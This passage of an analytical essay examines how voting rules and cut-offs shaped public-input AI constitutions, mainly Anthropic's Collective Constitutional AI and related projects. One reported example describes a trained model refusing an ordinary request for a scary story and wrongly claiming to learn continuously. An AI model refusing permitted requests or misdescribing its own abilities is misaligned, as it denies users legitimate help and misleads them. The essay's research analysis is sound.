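The test doesn't mention motive. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), a critique of Bachrach and Baratz, objects that they failed to distinguish covert control from a general bias in how a community works. Similarly, an organiser might choose a rule to keep an inconvenient demand off the list, or just because the software displays that rule first. A participant whose statement misses the list is equally affected either way, so the test should count both. Effects are also easier to establish than motive, because anyone with the vote matrix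 can calculate them, while evidence of motive may be in internal messages that outsiders never see. Motive still matters for blame and for the remedy. An organiser who didn't realise that the rule mattered may only need to see the alternatives, while one who chose it for its result has a reason to resist any check.

### Two objections

An organiser that fixed the rule before anyone voted has a partial defence against the charge that it steered the result. McKelvey's chair must know what everyone prefers, and Feld and colleagues note that a chair with incomplete information has less control. Someone who commits to a rule without knowing the votes can't tailor it to save a favourite statement or remove a disliked one.

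But organisers usually know a good deal in advance. They can consult opinion polls and run pilots, as Huang and colleagues did. They write the seed statements, so they can test which ones divide people before settling on a rule. They can also predict what kinds of statements will do well without knowing any individual votes. An organiser who knew only that most participants wanted a permissive chatbot could foresee that a bridging rule would hold back the majority's most contested demands. Committing to "group-aware consensus" also leaves much undecided, including the number of groups and the cut-off. An early commitment removes most of the organiser's control only if it covers those details too and is public, so that others can check that the organiser kept to it.

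A public commitment has a drawback, because participants who know the rule can exploit it. If the list has a fixed number of places and one group's opposition is enough to block a statement, members of that group could vote against everything the other side likes to make room for their own statements. That may be a reason to withhold some details until voting closes, but not afterwards.

The other objection is that some rule is unavoidable. This is correct, so a critic can't complain merely because the organiser chose a rule or because another rule would have given a different list. A parliament's rules of procedure also affect which laws pass, and few people consider every law illegitimate for that reason. But members of a parliament know the rules and can usually vote to change them.

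The complaint therefore has to be about accountability, meaning whether the organiser disclosed its choice, gave reasons for it and had to answer objections. Revel and Pénigaud ask designers to make such choices explicit so that people can judge whether they are legitimate and, where relevant, consent to them. Letting participants choose the rule would go further, but someone would still have to decide which rules to offer and how to count that vote.

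## What did the rule decide in Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI?

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) ran their public-input experiment in 2023. Huang and colleagues believe it produced the first language model trained on principles the public supplied as a group. They also published the votes, so anyone can check how group-aware consensus (GAC) and its cut-off affected the list of principles.

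### What people submitted and how they voted

The 1,002 participants, all US adults, started from 21 seed statements. The team wanted some of these to be controversial, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. To reduce nonsense and repetition, the team's version of Polis required participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

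Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The published chart shows 708 people in one and 386 in the other, 92 more in total than took part. Huang and colleagues explain in their project announcement that the chart uses the raw data, from before they removed invalid participants. The proportions, about 65 to 35, are still a fair guide to the groups' relative sizes.

GAC scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70, which a statement reaches with about 84% agreement in each of the two groups. The team also calculated a polarisation index, which is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed. Its median was 0.25, the value for a statement if 85% agree and 10% disagree. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave, and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides".

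The first conclusion fits the votes, but the second goes beyond them. The opinion groups were not political parties, and the team chose not to break the results down by demographics. Many statements were also requests hardly anyone would oppose, such as that the AI should be honest, reliable or respectful. CIP's *Community Models*, an account of later projects that reused GAC, observes that people easily agree on broad ideas like being fair but find it much harder to define what that means for an AI's behaviour.

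### Why the list stopped at 0.723

The team ended its list at 95 distinct ideas to match Anthropic's own constitution, which contains 95 ideas in 58 principles. Two people counted the public's ideas by separately splitting the statements into individual ideas and then resolving their differences. After merging and rewording, 75 principles remained, which appear in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*.

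Huang and colleagues say they matched the number of ideas partly because they had not changed their training algorithm and thought it more likely to work on a constitution of familiar length and density. They also wanted to compare the public's constitution with Anthropic's, which is easier if the two are similar in size.

These are good reasons in an experiment on whether a public constitution can work at all, but neither concerns how much support a principle should need. If Anthropic's staff had written a constitution with 60 ideas, the threshold would have been higher, and the public constitution would have lost some of its principles even with the same votes.

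The team mentions that it could have used every statement and given the high scorers more weight in training, chosen another threshold, or matched the number of principles instead of the number of ideas. The last option would have cut 17 of the 75 principles, leaving 58.

The scoring formula could easily have been different too. Huang and colleagues write that the team built a prototype for All Our Ideas, Salganik and Levy's tool for comparing ideas in pairs, and debated until launch whether to use it or Polis. With All Our Ideas, the team would have needed a different way to rank the results, because choices between pairs don't record who agrees with a statement.

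The public summaries made the rule hard to work out. The announcement describes the selected statements as those "that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups". That sounds like a minimum for each group, which GAC does not set. In a December 2023 policy memo summarising the work of Huang and colleagues, Anthropic wrote only that submissions were "consolidated" into a constitution, without mentioning scores, cut-offs or excluded statements. The full method is in the research paper, published in 2024.

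### What a score of 0.723 demands

If both groups support a statement equally, each needs about 85% agreement, because 0.85 × 0.85 is 0.7225. If one group is unanimous, 72.3% agreement in the other is enough. These figures are calculated from the published rule, without its correction for small samples.

With 65% of voters in the larger group and 35% in the smaller, three imaginary statements would fare like this:

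| Agree in larger group | Agree in smaller group | Approval share | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 89.5% | 0.70 | Out |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | In |
| 74% | 100% | 83.1% | 0.74 | In |

The statement in the first row has the most supporters but is the only one to fail. For every 1,000 voters, 105 people in the smaller group do not agree with it, which is enough to keep it off the list. The statement in the third row passes even though 169 people in the larger group do not agree with it.

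With groups of this size, however, how support divides between the groups affects the GAC result only for statements that between 82% and about 90% of voters support. Statements with more support always pass, and those with less always fail.

This weakens one common argument for GAC, which CIP contrasts with simple majority rule, "where 51% overrules 49%". An ordinary approval threshold of 85% would also have stopped a 51% majority, without any opinion groups. GAC's added benefit is protecting a smaller group against a majority of 85% or 89%, which is more modest.

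### What moderation removed and what the score removed

During moderation, CIP alone removed 852 of the 1,127 submitted statements, about three quarters, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic beforehand. No scoring rule could have restored them, because the team scored only the statements that remained.

Some of the rejected statements asked for things that training on principles can't provide, but the case for rejecting others is weaker. CIP rejected a statement that people with a criminal record should have restricted access to AI and that the product should limit illegal uses. A chatbot can't check criminal records, but the statement also expresses a view about who should be allowed to use the technology, and many people would have disagreed with it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people can disagree with their decisions. Where possible, they rewrote statements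 to keep them. "Never sexually harass" became a full sentence, and the final constitution has a principle against sexual harassment.

The median score of the remaining 275 statements was below the cut-off, so the score removed more than half of them. Huang and colleagues give two kinds of examples. The first is statements with low overall agreement, including "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and the proposals that AI should have emotion, give no advice, or be an ordained minister. In the published votes, 37% agreed that AI should have emotion and 48% disagreed, so that statement would have failed under any of the usual rules.

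Collective Constitutional AI gives the two seed statements on the common good and individual liberty as examples of statements that lacked consensus across the opinion groups. The votes don't quite fit this description, because the two groups held much the same views on both statements and the disagreement was within each group. Putting the common good first had the support of 57% of the larger group and 62% of the smaller, while putting individual liberty first had the support of 56% and 58%. Both statements failed because support was modest in both groups.

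A simple majority rule would have kept both statements, which got 59% and 57% of all votes cast on them, and the model would have had two contradictory principles. The evidence of support is also very uneven, because 953 people voted on the first statement and only 131 on the second.

A few popular statements were left out for some other reason. "AI should cite the sources of the information it is providing, when possible" had 111 supporters among 117 voters and a GAC of 0.91, yet none of the 75 principles asks for citations. The closest one encourages users to look at other sources. Huang and colleagues write that they looked for statements they could turn into principles suitable for training, which may explain the omission. If so, this step removed a statement that would have been kept under every scoring rule.

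An idea could also become a principle even if one version of it failed. The seed statement that the AI should never endorse conspiracy theories, or views commonly considered to be conspiracy theories, got 72% and missed the list. But a participant's statement against endorsing misinformation and expanding conspiracy theories or violence got 90% and was included.

Professional advice had no such replacement. Of the 347 people who voted on whether the AI should avoid acting as if it gives official medical or legal advice, 81% agreed and 11% disagreed, but the statement failed because its GAC was 0.66. Anthropic's own constitution has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice. Huang and colleagues list the medical one as an example of a principle with no close match in the public's constitution, even though a large majority wanted something close to it. Support dropped to 63%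 for a blunter statement that the AI should not give medical advice.

### The same votes under other rules

Huang and colleagues write that choosing the aggregation method, merging statements and rewording them all introduce "researcher degrees of freedom", meaning choices that other researchers could reasonably have made differently. They used a formula partly to limit their own influence. A formula stops a team from favouring individual statements as it goes along, but the team still chose the formula and the point at which to stop. They also note that they gave every statement the same weight, although people probably care about some principles more than others.

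"Collective Constitutional AI" suggests that future work include sensitivity analyses, which repeat the work with other reasonable choices to see how much the result changes. Although the data and code have been available since the announcement, nobody appears to have published a re-analysis of the votes under another rule.

Of the 21 seed statements, nine met the cut-off and became part of the constitution, and 12 did not. The table shows the two lowest-scoring seed statements that got in and nine of those that did not. Each group-aware consensus (GAC) score is the product of the two groups' agreement rates in the published votes.

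| What the AI should do | All voters | Larger group | Smaller group | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not say racist or sexist things | 87% | 89% | 86% | 0.76 | In |
| Give information only if very confident in it | 86% | 85% | 88% | 0.74 | In |
| Respect non-Western perspectives | 84% | 85% | 81% | 0.69 | Out |
| Not act as if giving official professional advice | 81% | 79% | 84% | 0.66 | Out |
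| Balance both sides on controversial political issues | 80% | 81% | 80% | 0.64 | Out |
| Protect free speech, even for offensive content | 73% | 75% | 70% | 0.53 | Out |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | 72% | 75% | 69% | 0.51 | Out |
| Support democracy | 66% | 67% | 65% | 0.44 | Out |
| Put the common good above individual rights | 59% | 57% | 62% | 0.35 | Out |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | 57% | 56% | 58% | 0.33 | Out |
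| Prioritise the needs of marginalised communities | 55% | 53% | 59% | 0.31 | Out |

An approval threshold of 85% or max-min agreement with a cut-off of 83% would have selected the same nine seed statements as GAC. The bridging formula made no difference to the selection among these statements because the two groups voted so similarly.

If the team had set the cut-off at 80% approval, the level newDemocracy looks for, the seeds on non-Western perspectives, professional advice and political balance would also have become principles. Under simple majority rule, all 21 seeds would have become principles.

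The treatment of passes also mattered. When people voted on respect for non-Western perspectives, 179 agreed, 17 (8%) disagreed and 18 passed. If the team had ignored passes, support would have been 91%, slightly higher than for not saying racist or sexist things, which did become a principle. The public constitution has no principle that mentions people from non-Western or less industrialised backgrounds, while Anthropic's own has four about avoiding offence or harm to them.

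Close to the cut-off, GAC sometimes reversed the order that approval share would have given. One participant proposed that the AI should process and simplify complex issues, and 93 of 109 voters (85.3%) agreed. Another proposed that it should be open and honest and go along with the flow of a conversation "without filter", and 89 of 105 (84.8%) agreed. The second proposal became a principle with a GAC of 0.73, while the first missed the cut-off with 0.71. The first had slightly more support overall but less in the smaller group.

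That result depended on very few people. If one more of the 38 people in the smaller group who voted on the statement about complex issues had supported it, it would have scored 0.735 and passed. The statement about talking without a filter would have failed with one fewer supporter in either group. Near the cutoff, the scores, though given to three decimal places, differed by less than the chance variation in who voted on each statement.

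The seeds are not a fair sample of all 275 statements, because the team wrote them and meant some of them to divide people, but they help show where the organiser's agenda power lay. The team could choose both the formula and the cut-off, and the instructions to participants mentioned neither. The cut-off clearly changed which principles were selected. Using GAC instead of approval share changed the result in at least one close case, but not for any of the seeds. The choice between the two formulas would matter more in a conversation where the groups were further apart.

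### What changed in the trained models

Anthropic trained two small models, one using a constitution of the public's 75 principles and the other using Anthropic's own constitution of 58. The training data, settings and random seeds were the same, so Huang and colleagues could attribute any difference in behaviour to the constitutions.

The models performed about equally well on two capability tests. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the public model scored 72.3% and the standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%, respectively.

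The clearest difference was in social bias. The Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) measures how often a model relies on a stereotype when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The public model had lower bias scores on all nine social dimensions in the test, with especially large improvements for disability and physical appearance. The team thinks the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the disability result, since Anthropic's constitution had no such focus.

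The models also answered questions from US opinion surveys, and the team measured how closely their answers resembled those of different political groups. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues believe this is because it more often declined to give a subjective opinion, probably because of the principles on impartiality. Those principles reflected the public's request for an unbiased chatbot, which is different from a request for one that shares people's opinions.

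Human raters saw little difference between the two models. The paper reports that the standard model led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness and describes this as only just statistically significant. A lead of that size means winning about 53% of direct comparisons. The earlier announcement had reported no significant difference. On helpfulness, the models were 2 points apart, well within the margin of error.

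None of these tests directly measured whether a model followed its constitution. The team did, however, collect examples using prompts on which it expected the models to differ. The public's constitution includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and when asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the standard model told one. Another of the public's principles favours responses that show learning from mistakes. Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model claimed to be learning continuously, while the standard model correctly replied that its knowledge was fixed by its training. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a single principle can change how a model behaves, sometimes for the worse.

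The comparison can't isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because the two constitutions had different authors and contents, and only one came from a vote. The public model's lower bias is evidence for this public constitution over Anthropic's, but it doesn't show whether GAC is better than another way of counting the same votes. The principles that the team credits with the main differences would probably have been selected under a different rule too. A statement that AI should be adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities had 94% support, and one that AI should be objective regardless of topic had 91%. Both were far above the cut-off under any of the three rules.

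Testing the rule would require building a second constitution from the same votes with another formula or cut-off, training a model on it in the same way, and comparing the two public models. The training prompts would also need to be chosen with the principles in mind. Anthropic used the same prompts for both of its models, which Huang and colleagues call "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no bearing on those prompts. If an 80% approval threshold added a principle on professional advice, it could affect the model only if the training prompts included requests for such advice. Judging by the seeds, varying the cut-off would probably make a larger difference than varying only the formula.

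## Which rules have other public-input projects for AI used?

In 2023, the year of Anthropic's experiment, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to shape the behaviour of AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, reviewed the projects and interviewed members of several teams. They found that almost all the projects were variations on Polis. This is not surprising, because OpenAI had asked for online methods that could handle at least 500 people, and its call for proposals described an imaginary system based on Polis. The teams differed more in what they did with the votes.

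The Inclusive AI team compared voting rules by asking people with disabilities in the US and people from the Global South to prioritise values for AI, using ranked voting and quadratic voting. In quadratic voting, each extra vote for the same item uses more of a voter's credits than the last. Moats and Ganguly report no significant difference between the two groups in how satisfied they were with the methods. But people can be equally satisfied with two rules that select different values, so this result doesn't show whether the choice of rule affected which values were prioritised.

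### Bridging scores and language models

Konya and colleagues, another of the ten teams, produced three policies for AI assistants, covering medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Each policy took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. In the first round, 250 to 300 Americans read about the issue, answered open questions and voted on each other's answers. A model predicted the missing votes, and the team scored each answer by its max-min agreement across demographic groups, such as Republicans or people over 55.

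GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, then summarised the highest-scoring answers and drafted policy clauses from them. For each clause, the software looked for the answer that best supported it. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 1 how far the clause followed from that answer, which Konya and colleagues call entailment. They ranked the clauses by this formula:

justification score = entailment × max-min agreement

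In the example, the clause told the AI to provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. According to the answer behind it, the AI should prioritise reputable sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional when users clearly intend to make a health decision based on vaccine information. The clause scored 0.48, the product of entailment (0.8) and max-min agreement (0.6).

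The answer didn't mention links or peer-reviewed studies, and the clause dropped the condition about health decisions. People who agreed with the answer might well have agreed with the clause, but at this stage they had not voted on it. The formula gives GPT-4's judgement as much weight as the votes, so a clause that restated an answer perfectly (an entailment of 1) would also score 0.48 if only 48% of the least favourable group agreed with the answer.

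The facilitators, rather than the score, determined which clauses went into the policy. GPT-4 typically generated 30 to 40, and the facilitators picked 7 to 15 that they considered diverse, coherent and well justified, without using a numerical cut-off. Konya and colleagues acknowledge that biased or ignorant facilitators could damage the legitimacy of the process, and suggest stricter guides, more automation and greater transparency.

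Experts then revised the draft. A doctor's comment led to a new clause that ranked medical sources by reliability, with medical society guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom. A second sample of the public gave feedback, and a third sample of about 1,000 people voted on each clause and on the whole policy. The clause on medical sources got 64% support. The whole medical policy got 75%, and at least 70% in every demographic group.

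This last vote measured support without removing anything. If the team had applied newDemocracy's 80% threshold to it, only two of the 11 clauses in the medical policy would have remained. One required the AI to make clear that it is not a qualified medical professional, and the other told it to offer general advice on a healthy lifestyle.

The organisers told participants the aim of the process and how their own round fitted into it, and they also told people in the final round how the policy had been developed. Three quarters of participants tended to trust the process, but a participant could understand these explanations without knowing that low agreement in a single group can rule out an answer.

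A later project addressed a much harder disagreement, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, with a similar method that grew out of the work OpenAI had funded. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dialogue among more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024. The researchers worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues and then a joint one.

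The team kept an answer if it passed either of two tests. The first required a minimum level of max-min agreement. The second, borrowed from Community Notes, estimated two numbers for each answer: its slant towards one side of the main disagreement, and its support after accounting for that slant. An answer passed if it was close enough to an ideal point with a slant of 0 and support of 2. Extra support could make up for some slant. For example, an answer with a slant of 0.5 and support of 1.3 is √(0.5² + 0.7²) = 0.86 from the ideal point, while an answer with no slant and support of 1.0 is 1.0 away.

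A language model extracted the distinct ideas from the selected answers and rewrote them as clear statements, with instructions to keep the participants' own words. Human experts reviewed the statements, and the participants voted on them. The final set had at least 84% agreement on each side. This vote is better evidence of support than a bridging score for the original answers, because people judged the final wording, which nobody did in Anthropic's experiment.

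The peacebuilding team chose both cut-offs. Representatives of every side reviewed the questions beforehand, and participants heard on a video call what the dialogue was for. The team knew it would have to convince sceptics that the other side could not skew the results. A rule that ignores the size of each side helps with that, provided participants know about it.

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used Polis and group-aware consensus (GAC) again for Community Models, a set of tools with which a community can write a constitution for its own chatbot. CIP presents GAC as protection against majority tyranny but doesn't give a numerical cut-off or say who chose one.

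In a very small community, CIP could not safely have reused the 0.723 cut-off from Anthropic's experiment. Suppose eight people form two opinion groups of four, and all eight agree with a statement. With Polis's correction for small samples, the estimate for each group is 5/6 and the GAC is 0.69, so the statement would miss the cut-off.

CIP tried the tools with Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers and a group for people returning to society after long prison terms. The last group's constitution required the chatbot to always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would have been unlikely to identify this need. A sample of the whole public might also have missed it, whatever the scoring rule, because few people in it would have been on parole.

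Community Models applies a constitution without retraining the chatbot. For each question, the AI considers the constitution, drafts an answer, checks it against the principles and revises it. All three communities finished their constitutions, but members often made little use of the chatbots afterwards. CIP now thinks that collective rules are more useful for systems individuals can't adjust for themselves, such as AI tutors across a school district.

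### Rankings in place of agree and disagree

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts a statement of a group's shared view. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on public policy questions with people in the UK (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings to select one. The members then criticise the winning draft, and the system produces revised versions in the same way. Participants preferred its statements to those written by human mediators.

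Only one draft can win, so there is no cut-off to set, but the outcome depends on the predicted rankings. In the example with nine voters and three medical drafts, the Schulze method selects B given everyone's true ranking. If the model wrongly predicted that one of B's two supporters ranks A first, B second and C last, A would have five of the nine first choices and win. The members' criticisms give them a chance to catch such a mistake before the group settles on a text.

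In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people living in 19 countries ranked chatbot answers instead of statements about how a chatbot should behave. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts for which the ideal response was debatable. OpenAI chose the prompts and supplied four possible answers to each, and participants explained their rankings.

Participants ranked answers without reviewing the Model Spec itself. OpenAI gave the Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, which ranked the same answers according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

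The 80% figure measures how closely participants' rankings matched the model's, not how many participants approved. If it is the percentage of the six possible pairs of the four answers that a participant and the model put in the same order, two random rankings would agree on half the pairs on average. OpenAI also points out that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec's text.

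OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested edits to the Spec and kept those that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the feedback and wrote proposals, and a model judged whether participants' written reasons supported the proposals. The researcher noticed participants' concern about indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, which the automated method missed.

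Either way, someone has to infer a general rule from people's reactions to particular answers. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily this can go wrong, using an example in which a user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" A reviewer preferred the longer of two replies because the shorter one sounded dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice might infer a principle in favour of detail. OpenAI reduced this risk by collecting written reasons, but it did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals.

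OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with the proposals. They weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits. OpenAI said that it was less likely to adopt changes to rules at the higher levels of the Spec. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, lists three outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the AI may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience.
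- **Refused:** more freedom to tailor political content, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults, until OpenAI had done more research and product work.

According to LLMBase, participants also supported the last two changes. OpenAI had a serious reason to hesitate over political targeting, since nothing prompts participants who compare single answers to consider what happens when someone generates millions of them. But no level of support required OpenAI to adopt a proposal, so counting the rankings differently could not have overcome its objections.

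Marci Harris of PopVox, cited by Moats and Ganguly, argued that exercises like those OpenAI funded in 2023 are only "market research" if nothing is at stake. That description fits the 2025 project less well, because OpenAI agreed to change the Spec. OpenAI had also drawn on pilot studies with about 1,000 people for some of the changes announced in its February 2025 update.

OpenAI has since worked on making people's reasons easier to inspect. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released *CoVal*, a dataset that pairs contested prompts with rubrics, which are explicit criteria for judging an answer. Scores based on the rubrics predicted human rankings outside the data used to build the rubrics. The rubrics could help outsiders check why a crowd preferred one answer, but OpenAI would still have to decide which preferences should change the Spec.

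### Grouping statements by their text

Bell and colleagues at Duke University developed a method that can produce general principles without a vote. They started with free-text answers from PRISM, an existing dataset in which people described the principles they thought AI should follow. A language model split each answer into separate principles. Another model converted each principle into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that software could measure how similar any two principles were.

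The software then grouped similar principles, using a clustering method designed to keep different sets of values represented. A language model summarised the five principles closest to the centre of each cluster. The researchers scored the summaries by centrality, or closeness to the middle of the whole collection, and kept as many of the highest-scoring ones as they wanted. They call centrality a "soft proxy for consensus".

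Centrality is a weak proxy for agreement because it depends on what people wrote, and nobody indicated whether they agreed with anyone else. Software may place "The AI should discuss politics" and "The AI should not discuss politics" close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words, even though the people who wrote them disagree. The final step can also undo some of the protection that clustering provides. A small group with unusual concerns may get its own cluster, but its summary will score badly if it is far from everyone else's.

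Language models split the answers, measure their similarity and write the summaries, so replacing one of these models could change the list even if the public's answers and the formula stayed the same. By contrast, anyone with the vote matrix from a Polis conversation can recalculate the approval share without a language model.

The method's second part derives principles from people's reasons for preferring one chatbot answer over another. Those principles are scored by how well they predict people's preferences, so human choices count in this part. Survey participants preferred the combined constitution to one from an earlier automated method that didn't use people's reasons. This result supports using written reasons, but it doesn't show that centrality can replace a vote, because neither constitution was produced by voting.

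Recursive Public, another of the ten projects OpenAI funded in 2023, also used language models to group statements by theme, but did so to show the variety of people's opinions. Its organizers, vTaiwan and the British policy institute Chatham House, worried that too much emphasis on consensus could hide that variety, so they displayed the themes as a map instead of extracting only the most popular statements.

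Moats and Ganguly report that representatives of vTaiwan told a workshop they use statements only to prompt in-person negotiations. They also report that Carl Miller, who worked on the project, said principles are a good starting point for discussion but not enough for developing policy. When people negotiate afterwards, someone can still raise a low-scoring statement and argue for an exception or a compromise. This makes the choice of scoring rule less important, and makes it more important who takes part in the negotiation and whether any of them will speak for the statement.

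### The constitutions in force in 2026

More than a dozen external reviewers, including the Harvard legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, commented on Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). Anthropic also consulted a California judge and a Vatican official. Zittrain noted that Anthropic has been open that the document is not a constitution in the legal sense, which would get its authority from the governed.

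Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" on 14 September 2026. It rejects the idea of welfare or legal personhood for AI and requires the AI to let a user turn it off.

There is no sign that a public vote shaped either document, and the Gazette mentions none. The evidence is weaker for Microsoft's code, because the Gazette doesn't explain how the company drafted it.

OpenAI considers public input when it revises its Model Spec, but staff have the final say. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes and that staff from across the company approve them. Public feedback is one of several regular sources of changes, along with problems found inside the company, new policies and new products.

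A developer that collects comments instead of votes has no aggregation rule to disclose. It can give one reviewer's objection more weight than another's, and outsiders have no vote matrix on which to test a different choice. Expert reviewers may well spot problems that voters would miss, such as two principles that conflict in an unusual case, but their comments can't show how many people support a principle.

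### The projects compared

| Project | Organiser | What people judged | How the selection worked | Who set the cut-off | What participants knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant policies, 2023 | Remesh and academic researchers, with OpenAI funding | Each other's answers, later the final clauses | Max-min agreement × entailment, then a choice by hand | Facilitators, who picked 7–15 clauses | The aim and stages of the process |
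| Peacebuilder dialogue, 2024 | Researchers and the Alliance for Middle East Peace | Each other's answers, later the reworded statements | Max-min agreement or a Community Notes score, then rewriting and a final vote | The project team | The purpose of the dialogue and the final wording |
| Community Models | CIP, with partner communities | Statements on Polis | GAC | Not stated | Not stated |
| Habermas Machine, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Drafts of the group's view | Schulze method applied to predicted rankings | Nobody, as one draft wins | The winning draft, which they could criticise |
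| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | Four chatbot answers per prompt | Comparison with a model's rankings, then internal review | OpenAI staff, with no fixed level of support | Not stated; they did not judge the final proposals |
| General principles from text, 2026 | Duke University researchers | Nothing; they described their values in writing | Clustering, then centrality | The researchers | Nothing about this rule, as they wrote for an earlier dataset |
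| Recursive Public, 2023 | vTaiwan and Chatham House | Statements on Polis | Grouping by theme, as a basis for negotiation | Nobody | Not stated |

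## Who counts as the other side?

A bridging rule rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, so an organiser must divide participants before scoring any statement. The organiser can ask people which side they belong to, or use software to look for groups in their votes or to place each person on a continuous scale.

A statement's score depends on how the organiser divides the voters. Suppose 1,000 people vote on "The AI should remember past conversations." Half of them are under 45, and 80% of these agree, compared with 40% of the older half. Each age group has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing people, who agree at the same rate. If the organiser divides people by age, the statement's max-min agreement is 0.40. If the organiser divides them by politics, 60% of each side agree and the score is 0.60. Both scores are correct, but dividing by politics hides the disagreement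 between young and old.

### Groups that participants declare

Konya and colleagues grouped Remesh participants by characteristics they had declared themselves, including political leaning, and compared agreement across the groups. This makes the result easy to explain. If at least 70% of every demographic group is said to support a policy, a critic can check the groups because they are named. The organiser can also announce the groups before anyone votes.

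In the dialogue between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, the conflict itself determined the sides. There is no such obvious division for a chatbot. Political leaning may matter a great deal for a statement about free speech and hardly at all for one about short answers. The organiser decides what to ask participants about themselves, and it can't calculate an agreement rate for a group it doesn't ask about. Asking about everything causes another problem, because with many small groups the lowest estimated agreement rate may be low by chance.

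### Groups found in the votes

Polis doesn't need labels, because it groups people by how they voted. It does this in four steps, which Small and colleagues describe.

Polis fills each empty cell with the statement's average vote, so it counts people who never saw a popular statement as mild or strong supporters of it. If 92 out of 100 voters agree and eight disagree, everyone who didn't vote on the statement gets +0.84, including those who would have rejected it. Polis then subtracts each statement's average, so the filled cells contribute nothing to a person's position on the map, and people who cast few votes end up near the centre.

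To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C ÷ Cp), where C is the number of statements and Cp is the number the person voted on. For someone who voted on 38 of 275 statements, the factor is 2.7. Small and colleagues warn that the correction can be too strong early on, because Polis tends to show people the most divisive statements first. They also found a bug that counted statements removed by moderators as if the participant had voted on them. If moderators had removed another 852 statements, as they did in Anthropic's experiment, the bug would have reduced the factor from 2.7 to about 1.1. Small and colleagues planned to fix the bug, so it may not have affected that experiment.

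Principal components analysis (PCA) reduces each person's votes to two numbers, which are the person's coordinates on the map. The first number is the weighted sum of votes that spreads people out the most. If people who want jokes about religion also tend to want swearing and political debate, a single number can capture most of their position on all three. The second number is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much of the remaining spread as possible.

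Polis then ignores any disagreement that the map doesn't capture, and the map is most likely to miss disagreement from small minorities. If everyone votes either agree (+1) or disagree (−1), the variance of the votes on a statement is 4p(1 − p), where p is the share who disagree. An even split gives 1, but a split of 8% to 92% gives only 0.29. A minority of 8% that differed from everyone else on ten statements would therefore add slightly less variance than an even split on three. If the conversation also had two larger divides, the map would need a third axis to show the minority's disagreement, but it has only two.

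Polis sorts people into groups using k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Polis first makes 100 small clusters, mainly to keep the display fast, and then combines them into larger groups, trying two, three, four and five.

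**Choosing the number of groups.** To choose among these four results, Polis uses the silhouette coefficient, which for a single point is:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

Here a is the point's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the point clearly belongs in its group, and a value near 0 means it lies on the border between two groups. Polis picks the number of groups that gives the best coefficient. While people are still voting, it adopts a new number only after that number has been best four times in a row.

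The procedure always divides participants into at least two groups, even if they agree on nearly everything. That may be why the two groups in Anthropic's experiment voted so similarly on the seed statements. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence of bridging if the groups barely differed to begin with.

The Computational Democracy Project describes k-means as very old, simple and limited in the patterns it can find, but relatively predictable and easy to interpret. The organiser doesn't choose the groups directly but can influence them, because the map depends on which statements people vote on. If most of the seed statements are about politics, the groups will probably be political.

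### A minority inside a larger group

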